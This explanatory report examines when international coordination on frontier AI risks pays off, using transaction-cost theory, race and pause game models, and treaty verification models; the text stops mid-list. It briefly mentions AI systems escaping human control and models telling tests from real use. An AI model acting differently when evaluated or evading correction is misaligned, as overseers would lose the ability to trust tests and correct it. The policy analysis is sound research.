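# When international coordination on AI risks improves outcomes and when it only adds costs

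## What coordination is meant to achieve and what it costs

International coordination on AI risks is any arrangement between states, from exchanging information to a binding ban, that is meant to change what each state does about AI. The debate centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building them. Supporters argue that a dangerous system built in one country can harm people everywhere, so no government can protect its citizens alone. Sceptics answer that agreements take years, expose secrets, hold back useful technology and often commit states only to what they already planned to do.

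### Why the risks cross borders

Misuse is the clearest example of a risk that crosses borders. Criminals in one country can use a model built in a second country to attack computers in a third. Accidents spread because many users depend on the same few systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can reach all of them at once. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Nothing would confine such systems to the country that built them.

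Economists call a spillover of this kind an externality. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) defines an externality as a situation in which an actor does not bear all the costs of its behaviour or does not reap all the benefits. Suppose that releasing a system a month early earns its developer $1 billion and adds $3 billion of expected damage worldwide, of which $500 million falls in the developer's own country. Early release benefits the developer and leaves its country with a net gain of $500 million, but the world as a whole loses $2 billion.

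Competition makes early release even more tempting. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off for governments, which may hesitate to slow their own developers if they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures. Countries that only adopt AI built elsewhere have little say in these decisions. Many also lack the means to audit or monitor the systems they use, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), though even well-governed states remain exposed through shared infrastructure and supply chains.

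Some AI harms stay mostly within one country. If a faulty hiring tool treats applicants there unfairly, that country's law can deal with most of the damage, and an international agreement would add little.

### Who could act

Few parties build frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count in which 64.5% of the notable models released in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres and is just as concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A single Taiwanese manufacturer,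 TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The governments with authority over these companies and the chip supply could therefore achieve a great deal by coordinating among themselves.

How long that will last depends on the danger. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that copying and deploying existing capabilities is easier and getting easier, which increases the number of parties that would have to cooperate. An agreement about the next generation of systems might need only two or three governments, while one about misuse of capabilities that many groups can already reproduce would need far more.

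Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States could, at least for a while, regulate frontier AI through domestic law without an international agreement if it kept its lead through export controls on chips and strong protection of its models against theft. But smugglers evade export controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

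### Four levels of coordination

Proposals for coordination range from light to heavy, and their costs differ in kind as well as in size.

| Level | What states undertake | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | They tell one another about incidents, test results and dangerous capabilities | Some exposed secrets; staff time; false reassurance if reports omit the worst |
| Common standards | They apply the same tests, definitions or safeguards, each under its own law | Long negotiations; less room to experiment; false reassurance if the tests are weak |
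| Reciprocal limits | Each restricts an activity, such as very large training runs, on condition that the others do so too | Monitoring; enforcement; exposed secrets; delay and forgone benefits |
| Prohibition | All of them stop a defined activity altogether | The costs of limits, with more forgone benefits and a larger prize for a state that cheats |

Common standards can be easy to maintain. If two countries both gain from using the same format for incident reports, neither has a reason to abandon it once they have settled on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* notes that agreements in coordination games are largely self-enforcing, because a party that deviates also hurts itself. The parties can still fail to agree at the outset, because each may hold out for the version that suits it best. A standard that requires developers to spend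 months on safety tests is harder to maintain, because a country could gain by letting its companies skip the tests while companies in other countries complete them.

Limits and prohibitions create that temptation on a larger scale. A state can free ride by staying out of the agreement while benefiting from the others' restraint, or it can join and secretly violate the terms. The strength of the temptation depends on the states' incentives, in particular on whether each would prefer restraint if it could trust the others. A prohibition is sometimes easier to police than a limit, because an inspector who finds any of the banned activity has found a violation and doesn't need to measure its extent.

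### What the costs consist of

Negotiation uses up officials' time and political goodwill, and governments usually have to make concessions to reach a deal. The drawbacks of coordination that Bengio and colleagues list include limits on national sovereignty, less experimentation with different rules and long negotiations. States guard their sovereignty most closely where security is at stake. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which proposes an international AI organisation, concedes that states would at first be reluctant to let it make decisions about weapons or about data mining that bears on national security.

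Delay is another drawback of coordination in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve markedly from month to month. A treaty can be out of date by the time it takes effect, and governments that expect one may put off making domestic rules.

It is hard to monitor an AI agreement without exposing secrets. Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and for a limit on training runs it could require extensive access to a rival's facilities. In the simplest methods that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In one method, inspectors re-run part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. Developers can also spread one training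 run over many sites, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. Most of the methods in the study needed years of research before anyone could use them, though Scher and Thiergart thought that physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

Members have to enforce an agreement themselves because there is no world government to do it. A state that punishes a violator with trade restrictions usually bears some of the economic cost itself.

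The other two costs arise even when everybody complies. Forgone benefits are the medical, scientific and commercial gains lost when an agreement delays or prevents AI systems. False reassurance is the danger that an agreement makes people less careful. For example, governments might agree to accept one another's safety tests. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict how models behave in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A certificate based on such tests could lead a country to drop precautions.

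### Coase, Keohane and transaction costs

An agreement's transaction costs are the costs of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing it, including the delay and the exposed secrets. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) what happens when one party's activity harms another and the two are free to bargain. Later economists drew the Coase theorem from his argument. In the version Medema (2020) gives, if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources will go to their efficient use no matter who holds the legal rights at the start.

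*After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) illustrates this with a paint factory whose soot dirties the clothes at a laundry. The laundry could protect itself for $20,000 by moving its drying indoors, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can still offer it, say, $15,000 to stop, and both gain. If the law holds the factory responsible, the factory pays to stop the soot itself, so the soot stops in both cases.

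Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing "very unrealistic". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. They will make a bargain only if it gains them more than these steps cost. In the example, the bargain saves $10,000 in total. If lawyers and inspections cost $12,000, the laundry does better to move its drying indoors than to bargain over the soot.

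The Coase theorem assumes clear legal liability, perfect information and zero transaction costs, and Keohane argues that relations between states meet none of these conditions. Because states are sovereign, the burden of an externality in effect falls on whoever suffers it. A country that fears a reckless training run abroad cannot sue to stop it, so it has to offer something in return for restraint, such as a trade concession or restraint of its own.

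Keohane inverted the theorem to explain why international institutions exist. He calls them regimes, meaning the shared principles, rules and procedures that lead states to expect certain behaviour of one another. Once governments have settled the basic rules, they need not reopen them for every new question. A standing organisation gives negotiators a place to meet and can supply information to all members on roughly equal terms. Grouping several issues together lets a state give way on one in return for help on another. Governments also have more reason to keep the rules, because breaking one damages their reputation in later dealings. For AI, this means that the first agreement may take by far the most effort, but that effort could be worthwhile because it makes later agreements easier to reach.

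Keohane states several limits to the argument. Regimes can serve narrow interests, and outsiders may lose more than members gain, as with a cartel. Very low bargaining costs can also do harm when there are more than two parties, because every coalition may break up as soon as someone makes one of its members a better offer. Keohane also remarks that a good economist compares the cost of a new institution with the cost of the failure it is supposed to correct. Every agreement has costs, though good institutions can reduce them, so we have to judge case by case whether an agreement only adds costs.

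### When an agreement improves outcomes

The comparison needs a baseline. The counterfactual effect of an agreement is the difference between what states do under it and what they would have done without it. An agreement improves outcomes if

counterfactual effect × harm averted per unit of change > total costs

where the harm and the costs include those of countries that did not sign, and the costs include forgone benefits and false reassurance as well as transaction costs.

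Suppose an agreement requires safety tests on ten new AI systems, the tests reduce the expected damage from each by $500 million, and negotiation and inspection cost $3 billion. If the developers would otherwise have tested none of the systems, the agreement reduces expected damage by $5 billion, for a net gain of $2 billion. If they would have tested eight anyway, the agreement reduces expected damage by only $1 billion, for a net loss of $2 billion, although compliance is perfect in both cases.

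Real agreements do not come with such figures. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, and the comparison is harder still because states most readily sign treaties that require little change. This makes depth, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would do anyway, a central difficulty in statistical studies of treaties. The harm is also uncertain. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred will accept burdens that look absurd to someone who puts it at one in a hundred thousand.

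An agreement can fail the test in three ways. Two governments might, for example, agree to cap the compute that any developer may use to train a single model.

An agreement may not change behaviour. If two countries agree on a cap twice as high as anything their developers were planning, the developers carry on as before, and the governments have still paid for the talks and the inspections. Keohane makes a related distinction between cooperation, which requires states to adjust what they do, and harmony, in which their separate policies already suit one another, so they have nothing to negotiate.

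An agreement may change behaviour without reducing the danger. Developers might respect the cap but make their models more capable by using more compute when the models run. Bengio and colleagues say this technique may already weaken rules based on training compute. Developers might also move their largest projects to a country that has not signed. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), the effectiveness of coordination depends partly on whether it covers the actors and activities relevant to the hazard. If the work moves somewhere with weaker safeguards, the agreement leaves the world less safe, even before counting its costs.

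Finally, an agreement may reduce the danger but do more harm than it prevents. The cap might prevent a few minor accidents while delaying valuable medical research by two years and giving each side's inspectors a close look at the other's chip designs. The same cap could be worthwhile later if verification became cheaper or if more capable systems could cause greater harm.

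## Game models of the AI race

Modellers use game theory to work out what states would do without an agreement. They list the players, their choices and how much each player values each possible result, then look for stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A game can have more than one stable outcome, and some may be bad for everybody.

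Two games recur in the literature on AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. In a trust game, also known as an assurance game or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and defects only if it fears the other will. States in a prisoner's dilemma will therefore break a promise of restraint unless they expect to suffer for it, while those in a trust game will keep the promise as long as each believes the other is keeping it.

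### Racing to the precipice

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

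A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to zero, the team that takes the most risk wins, and in equilibrium nobody takes any precautions.

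Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three states of knowledge. With µ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in this model because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and so has less to lose by taking risks. Teams' knowledge of where they stand also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks than one that doesn't know its position.

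When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. This level is just low enough that the second team gains nothing by cutting more corners. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8 and causes a disaster 20% of the time, compared with 90% for a leader that is only 0.1 ahead.

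However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal (high µ). With µ = 10 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster falls from about 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Making capabilities public can also be safer than keeping them private when both enmity and µ are low. Lower enmity always helps, and the report recommends building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

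The result on information counts against beginning coordination with information sharing, the lightest of the four levels. Stafford and Trager (2022) dispute how far the result applies in *The IAEA Solution*, arguing that it depends on teams knowing exactly what they must do to outdo one another, when nobody yet knows what a transformative system requires. The result also comes from a game that the teams play only once. In a race that lasts for years, a state with information about its rival's behaviour can respond to a broken promise, which can make promises worth keeping.

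Armstrong and colleagues use a single number, e, for how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds a disaster. A bigger prize for the winner and a milder disaster both raise e, so the model does not distinguish between them.

### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the prize and the danger separately. In their game, two states compete to build artificial superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields. Each state chooses once whether to race, developing AI at full speed with ordinary safety, or to pause, holding back until the system is judged safe. The game ends either in a safe win for one state and a safe loss for the other, or in a catastrophe for both.

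Four quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap is the lead of the stronger state, the frontrunner, over the weaker one, the laggard. It combines factors such as compute, research progress and GDP.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, is the harm that an uncontrolled superintelligence does to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be far greater than 1.
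- Uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the equations one of the two states always wins, so σ in effect sets how much luck counts compared with capability and speed.

A winner that paused never causes a catastrophe, and a winner that raced causes one 15% of the time. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that those surveys are very uncertain. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. If its chance is P when both states make the same choice, its chance when it races against a pausing rival is

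P ÷ (P + (1 − P) × e^(−0.15/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The smaller σ is, the more surely the racer wins.

Roussel and colleagues then find the values of C at which each state would switch from racing to pausing, both when its rival pauses and when its rival races. These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so harmful that both states pause whatever the other does. In Preemption, both race because each fears the rival's victory more than catastrophe. This world, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, is most likely when the states are nearly equal. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, but both states prefer the mutual pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because skimping on safety is its only real chance of winning.

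Pausing is more attractive to a state when winning the race would give it a smaller advantage, or when it is less certain that sprinting would bring victory.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two equally capable states compete, and the winner takes everything. Each state values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. If the winner raced, it causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 90% of the time.

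If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but only 85% of wins are safe, so that chance is worth 0.425. Both also face a 15% risk of catastrophe. If only one races, it wins safely 76.5% of the time (85% of its 90% chance of winning) and causes a catastrophe 13.5% of the time. The one that pauses wins safely 10% of the time and faces the same 13.5% risk.

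| What a state gets if | Payoff | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| it races alone | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.63 | −0.585 | −3.285 |
| both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −1.075 | −4.075 |
| it pauses alone | 0.1 − 0.135C | −0.035 | −1.25 | −3.95 |

When C is below about 1.96, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get less than they would from a mutual pause, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement could help both, but only if it is enforced. At C = 1, for example, a state that races alone gains 0.13 over a mutual pause, so the penalty for cheating has to be larger than that.

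Between about 1.96 and 21.7, each state does best by matching its rival, so an agreement needs only to assure each state that the other is pausing. Above about 21.7, each state pauses even if its rival races, so an agreement would not change what either state does and would only add transaction costs.

In the middle range, the assurance a state needs falls as C rises. At C = 2, just inside the range, a state should pause only if it is about 98% sure that its rival will. At C = 3 it needs to be two-thirds sure, and at C = 10 a 14% chance is enough. Near the lower end, states may want inspections almost as thorough as enforcement would require.

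C is easier to interpret as a willingness to gamble. A government that is certain to lose the race could instead take a gamble that ends in either victory or catastrophe. It would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to about 34% at C = 1.96, but only up to about 4.4% at C = 21.7. Governments in the middle range have limits between these two.

These ranges help explain a dispute about which game best describes the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it raises the risk of war between great powers, of loss of control and of damage to liberal democracy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start from a prisoner's dilemma instead, but they also find that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The disagreement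 is less about logic than about how serious governments think the danger is.

Subversion can occur only when the states are unequal. Suppose the frontrunner would win 95% of the time if both states made the same choice, C = 3, and the rest of the example is unchanged. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 5% to 32% and its payoff from 0.05 to about 0.13. The frontrunner still does better by pausing, with a payoff of about 0.53 compared with 0.36 if it joins the race. An agreement would then have to change the behaviour of the laggard, which has less to gain from keeping things as they are.

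States make repeated choices as a race unfolds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The paper finds the same three ranges: when the risk is low, only racing is stable; when it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are stable; and when it is high, only restraint is stable. The middle range exists because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits, and the range widens as that effect grows.

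In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient, and harder when firms keep unreleased systems secret. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though governments do not maximise profits.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much bleaker conclusion. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, which Tan takes to be a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks. It has a value V, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If it is safe, the second player receives a share S of its value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are

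first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as being first is better than being second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in either case, so it cancels out, leaving the condition V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π). The severity of the disaster, D, therefore has no effect on when the players deploy.

Suppose S = 0, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. Each player will deploy once V exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 37.5. If V is 30, the first to deploy expects to lose 6. But a player that lets its rival go first expects to lose 20, so both rush to deploy first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5, so a bigger disaster widens the region. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence,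 where a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change these payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. One is for a regulator to make whoever deploys first post collateral, forfeited if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to equal 2D, since a disaster would harm both players, and Tan accepts that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller amounts would still delay deployment somewhat.

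The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the second player 40% of the system's value would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which the two players' combined expected payoff is no longer negative. The winner's advantage plays a similar role in Roussel and colleagues' model, so under either model a treaty that shares the benefits of AI could reduce the temptation to race.

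### Whether one side's restraint lowers the risk

Roussel and colleagues find that the prospect of a large enough catastrophe deters racing, while Tan finds that the catastrophe's size makes no difference. They disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a state that holds back makes a catastrophe less likely.

In the worked example, the chance of catastrophe is zero if both states pause, 13.5% if one races and 15% if both do. A state that pauses while its rival races therefore lowers the joint risk by 1.5 percentage points and gives up 0.325 in expected winnings. Pausing is worthwhile only if C exceeds 0.325 ÷ 0.015, or about 21.7. If pausing lowered the risk by 7.5 points, a C of about 4.3 would be enough. As the reduction shrinks towards zero, the required C grows without limit. If pausing does not reduce the risk at all, racing is the best response to a racing rival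 however bad the catastrophe would be. This is Tan's case, in which the same risk applies whichever player deploys.

Tan also assumes that the rival is already racing, so a player can only deploy first or let the rival do so. Neither payoff covers the case where nobody deploys. If that outcome is worth zero, then in the example with V = 30 both players would prefer it to losing 6, and a player that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. On this reading, the suicide region is a trust game in which the players already don't trust each other to wait.

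Tan argues that if monitoring shows a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader can again weigh the harm a disaster would cause in its decision. But near the end of the race, a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants verification combined with a shared prize.

How much one state's restraint achieves depends partly on how much its rival learns from its discoveries. In an illustrative scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower slows down too and takes 12 months to catch up. But Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules raise the global risk of catastrophe while lowering the leader's own, because they slow the leader late in the race and let a racing follower catch up when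 AI systems are most dangerous.

The risk also depends on how many states build a superintelligence. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the race ends with the first winner, but in practice a losing state might go on to build its own. Each further attempt would add another chance of catastrophe, so a state that stayed out permanently would reduce the risk by more than 1.5 points.

Governments may also believe that their own restraint makes the world less safe. Tan calls the resulting incentive the saviour premium. If a player thinks its system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, then with D = 100 it sees an extra benefit of 10 in being first. In the example, that lowers its deployment threshold from 12.5 to zero. The premium grows with the severity of the disaster a player fears, so the players most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason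 to hurry. Both sides can believe that their own system is safer, although at least one must be wrong.

All of this weakens the case for pausing alone much more than the case for an agreement. A government that expects a careless rival to take its place gains little by pausing alone, but it could gain a great deal from an agreement that also restrains the rival.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

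A leader might also offer a laggard technology in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager examine such a bargain in a preliminary draft that takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its precedent. In their model, two states can do research in each period. A discovery brings immediate benefits and may turn out to be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which greatly benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states.

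Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. Sharing can be as simple as lifting export controls. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes.

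Whether both sides accept the bargain depends on how far the laggard trails the leader. When everyday AI advances bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts the bargain. When the benefits are larger, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and both sides may accept only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. In one numerical example, they cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little threat to share anything.

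High stakes can encourage sharing here, unlike in the models where a larger prize encourages racing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, there is no longer any gap at which the leader is willing to share, because it has less to fear from a race.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing succeeds. A laggard that takes payments instead of racing falls further behind every year. Eventually it can no longer threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or break it early. Sharing keeps the laggard able to race, which gives the leader a reason to honor the deal.

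For some parameter values, the bargain holds even without verification. Stafford and Trager first let the laggard do research in secret. Cheating is still unattractive if the breakthrough is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or harmful enough, since an accident would also reveal the laggard's secret research. They then let the leader hide its discoveries. The leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals, so the laggard can check that the leader is keeping to the schedule without knowing what it has found. Only one side can hide anything in each version, and Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need at least the ability to detect large-scale cheating.

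Under the bargain, the leader keeps working on transformative AI, but fewer states are trying to build it and the leader faces less pressure. This helps if the danger comes mainly from haste and repeated accidents, but not if the breakthrough itself threatens everybody. Stafford and Trager say that a complete ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies. They also assume that technology the leader has already tested is safe in the laggard's hands, which leaves out deliberate misuse.

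### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured C or W. The thresholds are also very sensitive to the other assumptions, as small changes to the worked example show.

| Version of the example | Racing dominates below | Each state pauses unprompted above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | C ≈ 2.0 | C ≈ 21.7 |
| A safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0 | C ≈ 1.1 | C ≈ 14.9 |
| A racer beats a pauser 68% of the time instead of 90% | C ≈ 0.8 | C ≈ 2.2 |
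| Racing causes catastrophe 5% of the time instead of 15% | C ≈ 7.9 | C ≈ 75 |

If two governments both put C at 5, they would be in a trust game under the first two versions, pause without any agreement under the third, and be in a prisoner's dilemma under the fourth.

Other models are just as sensitive to their assumptions. In *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate when two powers would keep an existing agreement. If victory is worth 1.5 times as much as continued cooperation and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement holds unless the first to defect would have more than a 74% chance of winning. If victory is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit drops to about 56%. Aarne and Petrie treat conquest by a rival as equal to a catastrophe, but admit that states would probably prefer being conquered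 by people to being destroyed by AI.

Governments act on their own estimates of C, which may differ. If one state in the worked example estimates C at 1 and the other at 10, the first races whatever the other does. The second would prefer a mutual pause, but its best response to a racing rival is to race. A single unconvinced government is therefore enough to start a race, and better evidence about the danger could help as much as better enforcement if it persuaded that government.

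The worked example also understates the drawbacks of pausing. When both states pause, one still gets a safe win and neither loses anything by waiting. In reality, delay means forgone benefits. At C = 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.225 more to each state than a mutual race, so it stops being worthwhile if losses from delay and transaction costs together exceed that amount.

Finally, these models treat a state as a single player with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that countries also have many internal contests. An American administration, for example, has to win elections every four years, which may favour short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. A president might reject a pause that would benefit the United States because its costs would arrive before the next election, or agree to one that a successor then abandons. Models that give each country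 a single set of payoffs can't be used to estimate how likely either outcome is.

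## Models of treaties: detection, secrecy and participation

A promise to pause achieves little if a state can break it unnoticed. Treaty modellers therefore study how likely detection must be to deter cheating, whether states will accept the inspections this requires, and how many states will sign.

### How much detection a pause needs

In the worked example of a race between two equal states, each gets 0.5 from a mutual pause, 0.425 − 0.15C from a mutual race and 0.765 − 0.135C from racing alone, where C is the cost of catastrophe. Suppose the two agree to pause and one of them secretly races. With probability d, the other finds out in time to race too, and the cheater gets only the mutual-race payoff. Otherwise the cheater races alone. Cheating does not pay if

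d × (0.425 − 0.15C) + (1 − d) × (0.765 − 0.135C) ≤ 0.5

Solving for d gives the chance of detection that the agreement needs.

| C | Detection needed | Gain from a mutual pause over a mutual race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.150 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.225 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 0.300 |
| 2 | none | 0.375 |

When C = 2, neither state gains by cheating if the other pauses, so monitoring serves only to reassure each state that the other is pausing.

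The last column caps what the agreement can cost each state because, as Gan points out, the gain from cooperation limits what a country will pay for verification. Governments that fear a catastrophe more therefore need less detection and can justify paying more for it.

Some costs fall only on states that comply, which makes cheating more attractive. For example, a state that secretly races avoids the delay that a pause imposes. At C = 1, a delay that costs each complying state 0.1 raises the detection needed from 37% to 65%. As that cost approaches 0.225, the detection needed approaches 100%.

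False alarms also weaken an agreement. If they set off a mutual race 10% of the time when both sides are complying, compliance is worth less, and the detection needed at C = 1 rises from 37% to 43%. An inspectorate that reports every suspicious sign might therefore do more harm than one that misses a few violations.

Detection also has to come early enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, considers two firms that have been developing AI no faster than safety research advances. Each sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag, so a firm that switches to full speed builds up a lead before its rival can respond. If safety research advances half as fast as AI development can, and the rival takes a year to notice, the cheater gains a lead equal to six months of work at full speed. It keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

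When the risk of disaster is low, even the shortest lag does not keep both firms from racing. At intermediate risk, restraint can last only if the lag is short enough. When the risk is high enough, restraint can last however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their progress before releasing a model, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

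Better monitoring can give each side a reason to wait for the other to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If monitoring is very noisy, each firm would learn too slowly that its rival had stopped, and could not reciprocate in time. Racing forever can then be a stable outcome, even though it makes disaster certain. Sufficiently precise monitoring rules this out, but each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Two governments with excellent intelligence might likewise wait for each other, which is a reason to set a common date for stopping.

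States that deal with each other for years can also punish a cheater by ending later cooperation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* analyses a repeated game in which the players cooperate until an alarm goes off and defect forever after. Cheating does not pay if

δψ × (loss per round from ended cooperation) ≥ (1 − δ) × (one-round gain from cheating)

where ψ is the chance that cheating raises an alarm, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Suppose cheating brings a single gain of 3 and the end of cooperation costs 1 in every later round. If δ is 0.9, a 33% chance of an alarm is enough. If δ is 0.7, even certain detection is not, because the player cares too little about the future. *The Tragedy of Productivity* acknowledges that nobody has measured either quantity for AI. The threat also loses its force if one successful violation could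 win the race outright, since the cheater would then have little to fear from later rounds.

How a treaty restrains its members affects what happens when it fails. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two ways of using tamper-resistant chips. If the chips only report their use, the victim of a violation can respond at once, so the cheater gains little. But both sides still have large amounts of unrestricted compute, so a collapse of the treaty could start an especially fast and dangerous race. If the chips block forbidden uses, ordinary cheating is much harder, but a state that finds a way around the block gains a bigger advantage because its rival's chips remain restricted.

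### Why states refuse inspections

A state can make its conduct easy to check by letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models why states often refuse, even when limits on arms would benefit both sides.

Two states, A and B, divide a disputed benefit worth 1 in each period. B may try to arm itself, and A may monitor it. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either takes costly action against B or offers it a share of the benefit. The action could be an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, and it ends the bargaining.
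2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to invest in arming. If the investment succeeds, everyone knows at once.
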